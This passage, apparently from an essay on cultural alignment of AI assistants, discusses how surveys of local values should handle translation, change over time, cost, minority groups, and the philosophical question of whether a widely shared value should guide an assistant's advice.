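The assistant may still need to know a norm that it does not follow. The answer key that Schuster and colleagues recovered for West Bank women includes the answer that it is not acceptable for a woman who feels threatened to seek protection outside her household. An assistant that advised a woman against seeking protection for that reason could do serious harm. The key also includes the belief that a woman who obtains her inheritance through a family court is more likely to be hit or hurt. An assistant that did not know of this belief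 might send a woman to court without warning her of the danger.

### Translation, time, cost and minorities

If residents speak more than one language, a difference in their answers may come from the translation. Crafa and colleagues took more care than most to avoid this. Two bilingual people translated the questionnaire into Canadian French, a third translated it back, two more reviewed the result, and ten French speakers tried it and commented on it. The team also replaced pairs of words that were much more common in one language than in the other.

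These steps can catch a wrong word, but they cannot show that "obligation" is equally strong in both languages. A stronger check is to give bilingual people one version or the other at random, so that any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the language of the questionnaire. This would have been easy in Montreal, since 93% of the French speakers and 79% of the English speakers were bilingual.

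Mistakes can still occur after a careful translation. In the Quebec study's results table, English speakers rated themselves as more assertive and French speakers rated themselves as more individualistic, but the text reports the opposite. A developer who relied on the wrong version would attribute each group's values to the other.

Values also change, so a result should include its date, and the test should eventually be repeated. How soon depends on the subject. Desmet and colleagues found that the main divisions over values in the United States had stayed the same for forty years, although the political parties had moved further apart. Schuster and colleagues suspect that they found so little agreement partly because views of women's roles in the West Bank were changing. The company could repeat only the six hard dilemmas every year or two, since answers to the easy ones are unlikely to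 change first.

The time and money required are a more serious objection for a small developer than for a large one. In the West Bank, 60 true-or-false statements took about 20 minutes per person. At that rate, the 1,800 interviews in the invented study would take 600 hours, and the dilemmas might take longer because people have to read them. Schuster and colleagues also trained 20 people for two and a half days. They warn that the cost of specialists may cancel out the savings from quick interviews.

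Simulated informants would be cheaper, but they pass the test too easily. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), researchers had a language model play four people from each of 20 countries and judge 310 moral dilemmas. The four agreed about 95% of the time, and the median eigenvalue ratio was over 22. All 20 countries passed with both models tested. The researchers took this as evidence that the four characters shared a coherent view. But a single model had played all four, and a test that every country passes so easily cannot help a developer find the countries where people disagree.

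Small minorities are the problem that more careful statistics can do least to solve. A community that makes up 3% of the population would contribute about 18 people to the sample of 600, too few to affect the eigenvalue ratio noticeably. *Measuring Political Culture in Multi-Ethnic Societies* suggests that minorities often differ from majorities in their values. It compared ethnic majorities and minorities in 16 countries on ten democratic values in the early 1990s. Of 259 comparisons, 134 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would have produced about 15. The company therefore has to decide in advance which minorities a wrong default could harm, and interview enough people from each to analyse each group separately.

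### Whether a shared value is one to follow

If 95% of residents had instead wanted the assistant to put family first even in the hard dilemmas, it still would not follow that the assistant ought to do so. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The company needs a further premise to make that step, and its choice of premise will affect how the assistant should behave.

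If an assistant should help people live by their own values, then whether a value is widely shared matters less than it seems. When a user's wishes are known, the assistant doesn't need to consider what her neighbours want. Their views help only when her wishes have to be guessed. A shared value is therefore a reasonable default, but it doesn't justify overriding a user who has said that she wants to take a job abroad.

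Other philosophers start from fairness. Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They hold that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process, because the systems' conduct has to be justifiable to the people it affects. On this view, a survey can inform the process but not replace it. An answer key doesn't show who bears the burden of a rule. If daughters are the ones who give up jobs to look after parents, the agreement of fathers and sons does little to justify the rule to them.

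An assistant's duties may also depend on its role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. This resembles D'Andrade's idea of institutionalised values. A resident can be devoted to her family and still think that a good adviser, like a good lawyer, sets out her options and leaves the decision to her. The company could test this by adding a third answer to each dilemma, in which the assistant explains both sides and recommends neither. If most residents chose that answer, they would still be devoted to family but would not want the assistant to favour it in its advice.

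There is still a case for giving a shared value some weight of its own, because people make plans that depend on it. A couple who spent their savings on their daughter's education, expecting her to care for them in old age, will suffer if she leaves, whether or not the expectation was wise. An assistant that ignored this would give her poor advice. The parents' reliance on her is a reason to mention their situation, and perhaps to look for a way to support them from abroad, but it does not establish that their claim should always come first.

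The best argument for tuning a system to a local value is that the alternative may not be neutral. An assistant that always recommends personal choice also favors one value over another, and its developer may have taken that preference from a different population without testing whether that population shares it.
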